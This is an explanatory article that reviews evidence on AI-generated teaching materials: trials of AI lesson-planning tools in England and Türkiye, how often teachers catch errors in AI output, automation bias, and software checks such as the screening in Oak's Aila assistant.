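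An earlier experiment, *PAIGE* (Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues, 2024), gave each of 180 American college students a textbook chapter, a general AI podcast based on it, or a podcast tailored to the student's profile. The tailored podcasts improved learning significantly, but only in some subjects.

The Taipei trial is easier to interpret because only the order of the problems differed between the groups. It shows that choosing well from existing problems can help, at least for beginners. Nobody compared this with writing new problems, so the trial doesn't show which works better.

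Choosing problems for each student from a shared stock requires much less checking than writing new ones. The course had ten modules with 40 problems each. AI drafted them, software tested that the solutions worked, and teaching assistants read and edited all 400 before students saw them. If each of the 770 students had instead received 15 newly written problems per module, the assistants would have had 115,500 to read. Students in Taipei could also report a faulty problem, and the team responded within 12 hours, so one report could protect everyone who was given that problem later.

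Preparing and checking materials in advance suits differences in prior knowledge because a few levels of difficulty cover most students. A publisher could similarly check three reading levels of the same text, or a translation into each of the main languages in a district. Preparing materials for students' interests is harder, since there are thousands of interests and they change every few months. The case for writing new text on demand is therefore strongest where nobody can predict what a student will need, but the evidence that tailoring text to interests improves learning is still mixed.

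### Why not match materials to learning styles?

Some systems also ask students for their "learning style", such as visual or auditory, and adjust the format to match. The podcasts in Do and colleagues' experiment were tailored to students' majors and interests as well as their learning styles, so the gains don't show that matching learning styles helps.

People do prefer some formats to others, but the theory of learning styles also claims that students learn more when the format matches their style. To test this, researchers have to teach both "visual" and "auditory" students with diagrams and with audio. Suppose the visual students score 70 with diagrams and 60 with audio, while the auditory students score 75 and 65. Diagrams are better for both groups, so knowing a student's style doesn't help in choosing a format. For the theory to be right, the auditory students would have to do better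 with audio. Psychologists have looked for that pattern for decades and have not found it reliably.

Evidence does support combining formats for all learners. Heldreth and colleagues cite research in which children remembered more of a story when they saw relevant pictures while listening. The best format also depends on the subject, since pronunciation needs sound and geometry needs diagrams. A system that labels a child an auditory learner might give her a geometry lesson with too few diagrams. A blind student's need for audio is different, because without it she can't access the content at all.

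### Texts with only one reader

The more closely a text fits one student, the fewer people will read it and notice its mistakes. Klein describes how an Arkansas teacher, Leslie Brown, gave her class an AI-written problem about superheroes. Some of the boys told her the problem was wrong about how Thor's hammer works. Brown would not have known, but several students had read the same problem and knew the films. If the software had written it for only one child, that child might not have cared or spoken up, and the mistake would probably have gone uncorrected.

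The teacher can't read every version either. Walkington and colleagues describe a trade-off between teachers' control and the close fit students ask for, because that fit is practical only if the model writes directly for each student. Checking a sample can show how often the texts are faulty, but it doesn't help a child who is already reading a faulty one. Unless the software keeps a copy, nobody else can find out what the child read.

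## What happens when teachers plan lessons with AI?

A teacher who generates one worksheet for a whole class can read it before her students do. Three randomised trials have tested what happens when teachers plan with AI. In two trials in England, teachers saved time, and other teachers who judged the materials found no loss of quality. In the third, in Türkiye, students became slightly less motivated when their teachers had an AI tool, and some did worse in exams. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the trials measured different things.

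### How much planning time teachers saved

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 259 teachers who taught science to 11- to 13-year-olds at 68 English schools. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, teachers at half of the schools prepared these lessons with ChatGPT and an online guide to using it, while those at the other half avoided generative AI. The researchers assigned whole schools to each group because science teachers often plan together, and a teacher in the group without AI might otherwise have used a quiz that a colleague had made with ChatGPT.

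In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly online diary. In their study plan, Roy, Aston and colleagues expected ChatGPT to slow teachers down at first, so they based the main result on weeks six to ten. In those weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing, compared with 81.5 minutes for teachers without AI, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

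The teachers saved this time without using ChatGPT very much. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers typically used it for about a third of these lessons. They mostly asked it for quiz questions or ideas for activities, and many could take the rest of a lesson from their department's slides. Teachers who were confident with technology saved more time, as did those less confident in their subject.

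The second trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson assistant. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials in English schools, funded the trial and published the results in October 2026. *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* covers 464 teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds in 108 schools. Over ten weeks in autumn 2025, teachers in the Aila group averaged 2 hours 30 minutes a week preparing lessons and resources, compared with 3 hours 19 minutes for the other group.

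Use was even lighter than in the first trial. According to the foundation's project summary, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, 81% of the Aila group tried the tool at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the trial went on. Aila is mainly for planning a lesson from scratch, which these teachers didn't often need to do. Many preferred other AI tools, and fewer than one in five felt Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

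Teachers who use Aila for 7% of their lessons could save a quarter of their planning time only if those lessons take much longer than average to plan. Suppose a teacher gives 25 lessons a week and, without Aila, spends 3 hours 19 minutes planning them, or about eight minutes a lesson. She would use Aila for fewer than two of those lessons, so it would have to save her about 28 minutes on each. That is possible if most of her lessons are nearly ready and the few she writes from scratch take most of an hour.

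Other features of the trials may have widened the gap. In the Aila trial, both groups were asked not to look for new resources on Oak's website. The Aila group could still get material based on Oak's lessons through Aila, but the comparison group lost a free source that many English teachers use. Teachers in both trials also knew which group they were in, and those testing a time-saving tool might have unintentionally rounded down their hours. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start but doesn't prevent this kind of error in the diaries. The foundation gave both results its "high" security rating, and some saving is very likely real, but its size is less certain.

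The saving in the Aila trial may have looked smaller because the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila. The 49 minutes is therefore the saving over whatever those teachers already used. The ChatGPT trial compared AI with no AI, which fairly reflected most teachers' habits in early 2024 but is now further from ordinary practice.

Both trials measured much smaller time savings than teachers report in some surveys. Users of Oak's resources estimated in 2025 that they saved four hours a week, which is more than the comparison group in the Aila trial spent on preparation in total. The survey covered different teachers and all of Oak's resources. People also find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken another way, whereas in a diary they only have to record how long this week's preparation took.

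### Lighter work, but often the same hours

Saving 49 minutes a week would add up to about 31 hours over a 38-week school year. The saving might not last, since teachers in both English trials used the tools less over time. It also doesn't necessarily shorten a teacher's week. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers typically used the saved time for other planning and teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload.

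A YouGov poll of 1,033 British teachers found a similar split. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 51% of those who used AI said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% said they were working fewer hours. The same hours were reported by 55%, and longer hours by 4%. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) adds that about one in ten teachers said AI had increased their workload.

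A teacher can reasonably report a lower workload even if she works the same hours. She may now spend the hour she used to spend typing out quiz questions on marking that she used to rush, or she may simply feel less pressed. Almost all the teachers in the Aila trial said lesson planning was a source of stress, so relief from it has some value even if she leaves school at the same time. Students could also benefit if she uses the hour to give better feedback, but neither English trial measured this.

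### What the English panels could judge

To check whether the time savings in the ChatGPT trial came with worse materials, the evaluators asked teachers for the resources from three lessons and paid schools £30 for each teacher who sent them. They planned to have five experienced science teachers rank 40 sets of resources from best to worst, without knowing which group each set came from. The panel's rankings showed no difference in quality between the groups.

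A blind ranking avoids the bias of a reviewer who expects AI to write badly, but 40 sets is a small sample. If each group supplied 20, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.9 SD or more, which would place a typical set from the weaker group below about four in five sets from the stronger one. Readers would probably notice a difference that large without a trial, and the comparison could easily have missed a smaller one. Poet and Aston also report that the evaluators received fewer resources than they had hoped for, and that teachers probably sent the ones they were happiest with, so the panel may have compared each group's best work.

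The evidence on Aila's quality is harder to assess. The foundation's announcement of the trial, *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can reduce workload while maintaining quality*, described an independent panel that would not know which teachers had used Aila. NFER, the research organisation that ran both trials, invited teachers in its *School and Teacher Information Sheet* to share a small selection of plans and resources. The foundation's summary of the results reports that independent teachers found the Aila group's resources "no worse", but does not give the number of judges or resources.

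"No worse" is also a weaker finding than "equally good". To test for it, researchers first choose the largest drop in quality they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. The result means little without that limit. It also matters which lessons the resources came from, because the group used Aila for only about one lesson in fourteen, and a random sample of its resources would mostly contain work made without Aila.

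Even a large panel with good samples would be judging only the written materials. It could tell whether a quiz was accurate, clear and right for the age group, but not whether the teacher understood why each question was included or had already used many similar quizzes that year. Three lessons from each teacher are too few to show how repetitive AI-written plans can be.

### Less enjoyable courses in Türkiye

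The English evaluators, Roy and colleagues, considered testing pupils as well but settled for measuring teachers' time. They calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on a standard science test. Only about a third of such a test would cover that term's topics, so an improvement of 0.2 SD on those topics would raise the whole score by only about 0.07 SD. Detecting that would take roughly eight times as many schools, because halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed.

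In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured students in a trial at a chain of private schools in Türkiye. In spring 2025, they randomly assigned teachers either to receive an AI teaching tool or to carry on as usual. The tool ran on GPT-4o and followed the national curriculum. The analysis, which appeared in June 2026, covers ten weeks, 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. Kirschner adds in *Efficient ≠ Good* that the trial took place in 14 schools and that some teachers also received weekly reminders showing how much they had used the tool.

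Students rated courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important when their teachers had the tool. Their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) was 0.11 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, which is small for one student but noticeable across a school. The drop was larger in courses whose teachers used AI heavily before the trial.

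Nobody told the students that AI had written their worksheets, so they can't simply have been reacting to that information. Some may have guessed, and others may have found the lessons duller without wondering why.

Average exam scores did not change significantly. But Kirschner reports that among students of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. Among students of stronger teachers, the tool did no reliable harm and may have helped slightly. A split like this is easy to miss in an average. If half the students lost 0.129 SD and the other half gained 0.05 SD, the average would fall by only 0.04 SD, which would probably be too small to detect in a trial of this size.

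There are two reasons to be cautious about the split. Barshay (2026) explains in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the researchers used students' earlier marks to identify weaker teachers. A teacher whose class had low marks may teach badly, or she may teach well and have a class that started behind. In the second case, the trial would have found that generated materials suit struggling students poorly, which would need a different remedy. Results for part of a sample are also more likely to arise by chance than results for the whole.

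The exams were standardised and came from outside the schools, so lenient marking does not explain the results. However, many students scored close to the maximum, and this ceiling effect would have made any benefit for students who were already doing well hard to detect.

As in the Aila trial, teachers in the Türkiye comparison group could use other AI tools. The Türkiye trial therefore measured the effect of giving teachers this particular tool, and regularly encouraging some of them to use it, rather than the difference between teaching with and without AI. If ChatGPT on a teacher's own account has the same effect on students, the harm from AI compared with no AI would be larger than 0.11 SD.

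### Did teachers use what they got unchanged?

The leading explanation for the Turkish results is that teachers added little of their own work to the AI output they gave students. Sungu told Barshay that teachers may be using AI as a "crutch", and that stronger teachers may treat its output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. Walker and colleagues write that teachers mostly accepted the materials "with minimal revision".

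According to Kirschner, about two-thirds of the teachers' chats were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Far fewer were about things like misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median chat contained two teacher prompts. The paper, as Kirschner quotes it, concludes that teachers "typically accepted AI-generated outputs with minimal iteration".

Iteration means asking the chatbot for changes, but teachers can also revise its output afterwards, in a word processor or with a pen. Two teachers might each ask for a set of homework questions and then an answer key. One might hand out the questions unchanged, while the other spends half an hour deleting some, rewriting others and adding one about a mistake her class made. Both conversations would contain two prompts. Barshay reports that the researchers neither observed lessons nor analysed the materials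 teachers used, so they could not tell these two teachers apart.

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial also rarely asked ChatGPT to refine its answers, yet the panel saw no difference in their resources. The number of follow-up prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of what students finally receive. In the Aila trial, many teachers adapted the tool's output before using it. The mathematics teachers in Walkington and colleagues' study kept asking for changes, but they had been trained and researchers were listening to them.

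Unchanged materials may still have been part of the cause. Sungu suggests that teachers who use generated materials lose their "personal voice", and that uniform lessons become boring even if nothing in them is wrong. A chemistry teacher might normally explain reaction rates with a story about ruining a batch of jam. Her generated notes would probably use a sound but standard example instead, and her students might not know they had missed her story.

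Kirschner puts more weight on what planning does for the teacher. He argues that teachers come to understand a lesson by choosing examples, predicting misconceptions and deciding what comes next, so a tool that does this for them leaves them less prepared even if its plan is good. He acknowledges that this applies equally to a textbook's teacher edition or a colleague's slides. This makes his argument harder to test in this trial, since teachers in the comparison group may have relied on such materials too.

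The trial can't rule out other possibilities. When a worksheet takes ten seconds to make, teachers may set more of them and hold fewer discussions, and students could dislike that change even if every worksheet were excellent. The notes may also have been too hard to read. In the ChatGPT trial, the model's usual style was too dense for many younger secondary pupils unless the teacher specified a reading age.

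An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could give every teacher the same tool, ask a randomly chosen half to edit each item before using it, and save both the tool's output and the version students received. If motivation fell only where teachers changed nothing, that would be strong evidence that the lack of editing was responsible. If it fell equally in both groups, editing would not be enough to prevent the harm.

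### How all three results can be true

| | ChatGPT, England | Aila, England | GPT-4o tool, Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group could use AI | No | Yes, other tools | Yes, other tools |
| Preparation time | 31% less | 24% less | Not reported |
| Quality of materials | No difference found | No worse | Not judged |
| Student motivation | Not measured | Not measured | 0.11 SD lower |
| Exam scores | Not measured | Not measured | No significant change on average |

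Suppose a teacher replaces a worksheet that took her 40 minutes to make with an AI-generated one that took 10. She records the 30 minutes saved in her diary, and a panel ranks the two worksheets equally. Her students may still enjoy the lesson less if she comes to class knowing the material less well, or if this is their fifth similar worksheet in a row.

The trials differed in more than what they measured. Teachers in England used their tools for a minority of lessons, and most of the science teachers were experienced specialists with plenty of existing resources. NFER (2025) also limited the Aila trial to teachers who planned to make at least some resources from scratch and did not already use Aila regularly. If the researchers in England had surveyed pupils, they might have found no drop in motivation, because teachers used AI for too few lessons. Similarly, a panel in Türkiye might have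 judged the generated materials to be worse. Both are guesses that another trial could test.

In both English trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time, and new teachers also benefited more from Aila. In Türkiye, the students of lower-performing teachers lost the most. These are not necessarily the same kinds of teacher, since confidence and experience don't guarantee good teaching. But a teacher who is unsure of a topic has the most work to hand over and is less able to judge the quality of what the AI produces. Poet and Aston suggest that checking the output may be a bigger task for these teachers. Time diaries would not show whether teachers saved time by typing less or by skipping these checks.

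Sungu and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but doesn't bear all the consequences. The teacher saves time and may not notice that her students get a duller lesson. On average, teachers in the trial did not change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, but those who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. The researchers suggest that teachers may be impressed by AI at first and see its drawbacks later.

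### Ten other studies of tools for educators

Walker and colleagues found only 12 studies of AI tools for educators that were strong enough to show cause and effect. Their review covered research up to June 2026, so it did not include the Aila results. Only the ChatGPT trial and the Turkish trial were mainly about making lesson materials.

| What the AI did | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote lesson materials | 2 | Less preparation time in England, lower student motivation in Türkiye |
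| Gave or drafted feedback on students' work | 3 | More feedback from teaching assistants, and better essays in Brazil |
| Suggested or drafted a tutor's messages | 2 | Better mastery with one tool, and results at least as good as human tutoring with the other |
| Reported on students' progress | 3 | More completed assignments in one study, better results or narrower gaps in the others |
| Commented on the educator's own teaching | 2 | More questions that probed students' thinking, or more use of students' ideas |

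Several of these studies also found immediate benefits but no improvement in later learning. In one, 11 teaching assistants at an American university marked economics essays, sometimes with suggested comments that they could adopt, edit or discard. With the suggestions, they gave nearly twice as much feedback, and better feedback, in the same time. Their students wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test. In another, 874 American teachers received reports on their students' assignments, and some could get reports with AI summaries. Those teachers' students started and completed more assignments, but class scores did not improve.

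The results for Tutor CoPilot were almost the opposite of those in Türkiye. The tool gave 900 American tutors suggestions during live mathematics sessions with 1,800 students. Students became 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and gains were largest for those whose tutors had less experience or lower ratings. Walker and colleagues caution that the tools and tasks differed too much to isolate the reason. One plausible explanation is that a tutor receives a short suggestion just after a student makes a mistake and can see from the next answer whether it helped, while a teacher who generates homework may not learn that it was confusing until she marks it days later.

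Adding people does not always improve the result, though. In a study of about 19,000 Brazilian students, published in 2021, before ChatGPT, automated feedback raised essay scores. Adding human graders did not raise them further, even though students thought the feedback was better. This suggests that human involvement needs testing just as AI does, but essay scoring is a narrower task than planning a course, so the study does not show that teachers can stop reading generated lessons.

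The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes the next English trial, which will run from February to May 2027. Researchers will give some college departments short guidance on using Microsoft's assistant and compare them with departments that plan as usual, with or without AI. They will collect diaries and lesson materials, and will come closer to the classroom by observing some lessons. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guidance and will also evaluate it, so the evaluation will be less independent than in the two earlier English trials. The researchers will again mainly compare planning time and the quality of materials, and they do not plan to test what students learn.

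## Do teachers find and correct the faults?

Teachers are mostly responsible for catching faults in generated materials. According to *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, policy guidance calls for educators to use AI for speed and ideas but to judge for themselves what is reliable. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), many educators said they had noticed false statements in AI output, and many limited the risk by generating only materials they could read before students did. "We always double check," one said. How much this protects students depends on how many of the faults teachers notice.

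### How many errors get past a check

The share of items that reach students with an error is the share that were wrong to begin with multiplied by the share of errors the teacher misses. If 5% of items are wrong and the teacher catches 60% of the errors, she misses 40%, so 2% of the items her students see are wrong (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). If errors occur independently, her check cuts the proportion of 20-item worksheets with at least one error from 64% to 33%.

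This assumes she corrects every error she finds. If she corrects only four in five of them, 2.6% of items will still be wrong.

The share she catches also depends on the model. Suppose she catches 90% of obvious errors, such as an impossible answer, but only 15% of subtle ones, such as a second option that a good student could defend. A better model will probably remove more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones. Here are invented figures for 2,000 items:

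| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 20 |
| Share of all errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Items still wrong after the check | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The teacher is just as careful in both cases, and her students are better off with the better model. But with that model, she reads the same amount to remove 7 or 8 errors instead of 60.

A teacher may also check less carefully when mistakes are rare. If she finds one on every worksheet, she has good reason to keep looking, but after forty clean worksheets she may start to skim. This seems likely, though it is an argument rather than a finding about teachers.

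### Experiments with deliberate errors

No published experiment seems to have given teachers AI-generated worksheets with known errors and counted how many they found. The closest experiments tested whether people would correct a wrong score.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers four were right, so the fair grade was 8, and for others one was right, so the fair grade was 2. In both cases, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

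| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade was too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Grade was too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%. It made no clear difference for lenient grades.

Most of the remaining error had little to do with AI, since teachers also ended well short of the fair grade when they thought a colleague had given the initial grade. They seem to have stayed close to the first number they saw, which psychologists call anchoring. Teachers may therefore check a colleague's worksheets too little as well.

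The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and little effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that teachers who are confident with technology are better checkers.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the AI's apparent competence. This explanation is less secure because they asked about competence only after teachers had graded the work, and teachers rated the human grader as more able. They also argue that teachers who miss such visible errors would be even less likely to notice subtle flaws in teaching content. That may be right, but teachers can compromise on a grade more easily than on a sum. A teacher who works out 1/4 + 3/8 has no reason to settle halfway between her answer and the answer key's.

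Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos themselves on ten criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong. The researchers had changed some of its ratings by at least two points. The participants objected to 44% of these planted errors, including 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turned the worst rating into the best or the reverse.

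The researchers planted only errors that could be detected without outside knowledge, but one video also contained an unplanted error that required it. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, when they actually copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

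The experts also objected to 10% of the AI's sound ratings. Suppose a teacher checked 1,000 items as accurately as the experts did, and 5% of the items were wrong. She would object to 22 of the 50 faulty items and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about four in five of her objections would be mistaken. If only 1% were wrong, she would find about 4 errors and object to 99 sound items. A teacher whose objections are nearly always mistaken has good reason to stop raising them, so this is another way that rarer errors could make checking worse.

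People can miss errors even when told that they exist. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students had to analyse the mistakes in a ChatGPT solution that contained three; 37% found all three and 23% found none.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms in research on aviation and monitoring tasks. People either overlook a problem because the system did not flag it or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Researchers have also found automation bias in doctors who use AI for diagnosis. Its strength depends on the task, the software and whether people are held accountable for the result.

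Effort also affects whether people correct faults. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. They were not checking lessons, but teachers face a similar choice. Deleting a bad question takes a second, while writing a better one may take ten minutes, and a tired teacher may persuade herself that the original is good enough.

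The most direct evidence of automation bias among teachers comes from the Greek experiment, where the effect appeared only for harsh grades. Passing on AI output unchanged is not always automation bias, since the output may be good. Teachers can also distrust AI too much.

### What 17 tutors changed

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* provides one of the most detailed records of people checking AI output during live tutoring. It describes a British trial in which 17 qualified teachers worked as tutors on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. In some sessions the tutor wrote to the pupil directly. In others Google's LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

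Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Their typical edit altered only a few words, and some just removed an emoji. The reasons fell mainly into three groups:

- **Pacing (44.3% of edits).** LearnLM often kept asking pupils to explain an answer they had already got right. Tutors let them move on before they lost patience.
- **Factual or contextual clarity (33.6%).** For example, a tutor replaced a question about subtracting 0 from 20 on a graph with "So how many students are in the class?"
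- **Tone (19.5%).** Tutors made messages sound less artificial, or acknowledged a pupil they had helped before.

Most of the edits therefore fixed problems that a fact-checker would not have flagged. The simple model of errors leaves out this benefit, which depends on the tutor's sense of how a particular pupil feels.

The trial is much weaker evidence of what share of the errors the tutors caught. The count of five factual errors covers only the drafts they changed, so it omits any errors in messages they approved without changes. If they caught 60% of the errors, the drafts contained about eight and three reached pupils. If they caught 20%, the drafts contained 25 and 20 reached pupils. Either total would be low for 3,617 messages, but the 0.1% error rate is a minimum.

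The trial also cannot show how much the tutors' checking helped pupils learn, because no pupils used LearnLM without supervision. After a session with supervised LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 percentage points in favour of human tutors alone to 12.4 in favour of supervised LearnLM.

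The conditions were also easier than those a teacher faces when checking a worksheet. LearnLM had the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, and tutors had only short messages to read.

Teachers also leave most AI-written feedback unchanged. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 drafts that 117 teachers received on Tutoria, a platform for marking short answers. The teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any. Some of the teachers who made no edits may have had little to correct, since teachers saw only about 12 drafts each on average.

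When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the feedback, from 48 words to 41 on average, and kept its meaning. A few edits reversed the judgement, as when one teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may send a draft unchanged because they are short of time rather than because they agree with it, and that shortening feedback can remove explanations students need.

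Students sometimes notice problems that remain after a teacher's review. Teachers in the follow-up study by Walkington and colleagues reported no mathematical errors in the final problems, but students commented 18 times that the mathematics was unclear. One student couldn't tell whether a number was positive or negative.

### Who knows enough to check?

Teachers need some knowledge of a subject to check AI-generated explanations of it. One teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* called it highly risky to use AI without knowing the subject. Another warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher without that knowledge would pass the errors on. A third tried twice to teach a lesson with AI support, but the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook.

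This is a problem for new teachers and those unsure of their subject, who tended to gain the most from AI in the English trials. A geography teacher covering a physics class can get a worksheet on circuits in seconds, but she may not notice that one answer treats a parallel circuit as a series circuit.

Her own worksheet might have been worse, though. If 8% of the physics questions she wrote were wrong, compared with 2% of those from a good model, her students would see fewer errors with the generated worksheet even if she caught none of them. The generated worksheet compares less favourably on whether its questions fit the course and address common misconceptions, and she is poorly placed to judge that too. If she hands it out without working through it, she may be unable to help a student who gets stuck.

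It is also unclear how much of the problem is inexperience. In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received feedback from an expert, another trainee or AI on a learning goal they had to revise. They were poor at guessing the source, but they made more use of better feedback. This suggests that beginners can respond to quality without knowing the source, although the researchers did not test whether they would reject wrong advice. Walker and colleagues call for more research on how teachers' expertise affects their ability to evaluate and adapt AI output.

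Subject experts can also miss many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed to test AI models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the company behind the project, revised 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12 (42% in all) after an AI-assisted review in 2026. School exercises are far easier to check than these problems.

### Can teachers get better at checking?

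One promising habit is to judge the work before looking at the AI's feedback. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) had teaching assistants grade each piece of work before they saw the AI's draft feedback, because two course instructors worried that they would rely on it too much. Assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) described doing much the same by choice, using the AI's suggestions as a second opinion. The software adopted none of these suggestions by default. The assistants said the AI caught student mistakes they had overlooked, but one said that if it wrongly praised something, "I might skip over something."

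Neither study measured how many AI errors this habit catches. Walker and colleagues describe a small experiment with 42 American undergraduates, in which students who had to answer before consulting AI rated it as less credible than students who could use it freely. Students who had to verify its output did not rate it significantly differently from the free-use group. Lower trust may be a first step toward catching more errors, but it doesn't guarantee that. A teacher can apply the idea by covering the answer key and solving the problems herself, which also shows her where students are likely to struggle.

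Training probably works best if it is specific. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an attempt to teach ordinary users where a language model tends to fail. They became better at predicting its failures in 10 subjects, 9 of which were named in the training, and worse in 4. A biology teacher might therefore learn more from "look for a second correct option in questions about embryos" than from "AI can make mistakes". Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers in the kinds of errors AI makes, but did not test whether it works.

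A checklist could remind a teacher to work out the answers, compare the questions with the textbook and check whether more than one option is correct. No one seems to have measured how a checklist affects the number of faulty items teachers catch. The Greek teachers had more help than a checklist gives, because the screen showed which answers were right, but they still left much of the error in place. Software could also explain its suggestions. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, is designed to test whether a short rationale helps teachers accept correct AI grades and reject wrong ones. A persuasive rationale could also lead teachers to accept a wrong grade.

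All of these methods take time. The undergraduates who checked ChatGPT's algebra hints took about 38 seconds per hint. At that speed, a teacher would need nearly 13 minutes to check a 20-item worksheet. Science teachers in the English ChatGPT trial saved 25 minutes a week, after whatever checking they already did. Checking two more such worksheets a week at the same speed would use up the whole saving.

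## Can software check the materials instead?

Software can check every item in a generated course in the same way, however many there are. An ordinary program can test items against fixed rules, for instance by redoing a sum. These checks are dependable but cover few kinds of fault. A language model can score items against a written rubric, which is called automatic evaluation. This can cover almost any kind of fault, but the scores often differ from those of experts.

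### What a program can settle

| Part of the check | What a program can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whether 1/4 + 3/8 is 5/8 | Whether the story calls for that sum |
| Program code | Whether the solution runs and passes its tests | Whether the tests are right |
| Reading level | Sentence length and word familiarity | Whether the reader can follow the reasoning |
| Curriculum codes | Whether the code exists and belongs to this school year | Whether the exercise practises that skill |
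| Picture descriptions | Whether each picture has one | Whether it helps, or gives away the answer |

Suppose the pizza problem said that Leo ate 3/8 of what Maya left. The correct answer would then be 17/32, but a program that only redid the sum in the answer key would still accept 5/8. Catching the mistake requires checking the key against the wording of the problem.

Reading scores have a similar gap, as the shortened sentences about the melting ice showed. Learning Commons, which builds evaluators for AI-written text, therefore scores features such as vocabulary, structure and assumed knowledge separately. Its *Current and planned evaluators* lists checking whether text matches chosen curriculum standards as future work.

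### How Aila makes and screens a lesson

Aila, the lesson assistant that saved English primary teachers planning time in a randomised trial, combines several kinds of check. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes how it worked in December 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o:

1. **Start.** The teacher enters a subject, an age group or a title, and the software creates an empty lesson plan.
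2. **Retrieval.** The software has converted Oak's lessons into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can find the ones closest to her request. A second model ranks them, and she can choose one as the basis for her own.
3. **Drafting.** She and the model fill in the plan through a chat, including the aims, likely misconceptions, explanations, practice tasks and two quizzes. She can change any part, for example by choosing "make this harder".
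4. **Screening.** A separate copy of the model, which cannot see the conversation, labels the content as safe, in need of guidance, or toxic. Toxic content ends the session.
5. **Download.** She gets slides, a worksheet and quizzes, all of which she can still edit.

The screening model checks for harm. According to Oak National Academy's *AI Safety Policy* (2025), the guidance label covers topics such as practical activities, violence and upsetting language. An answer key that gives 4/12 for the pizza problem would pass as safe. The policy makes teachers the "final gatekeepers" and requires them to review what Aila produces.

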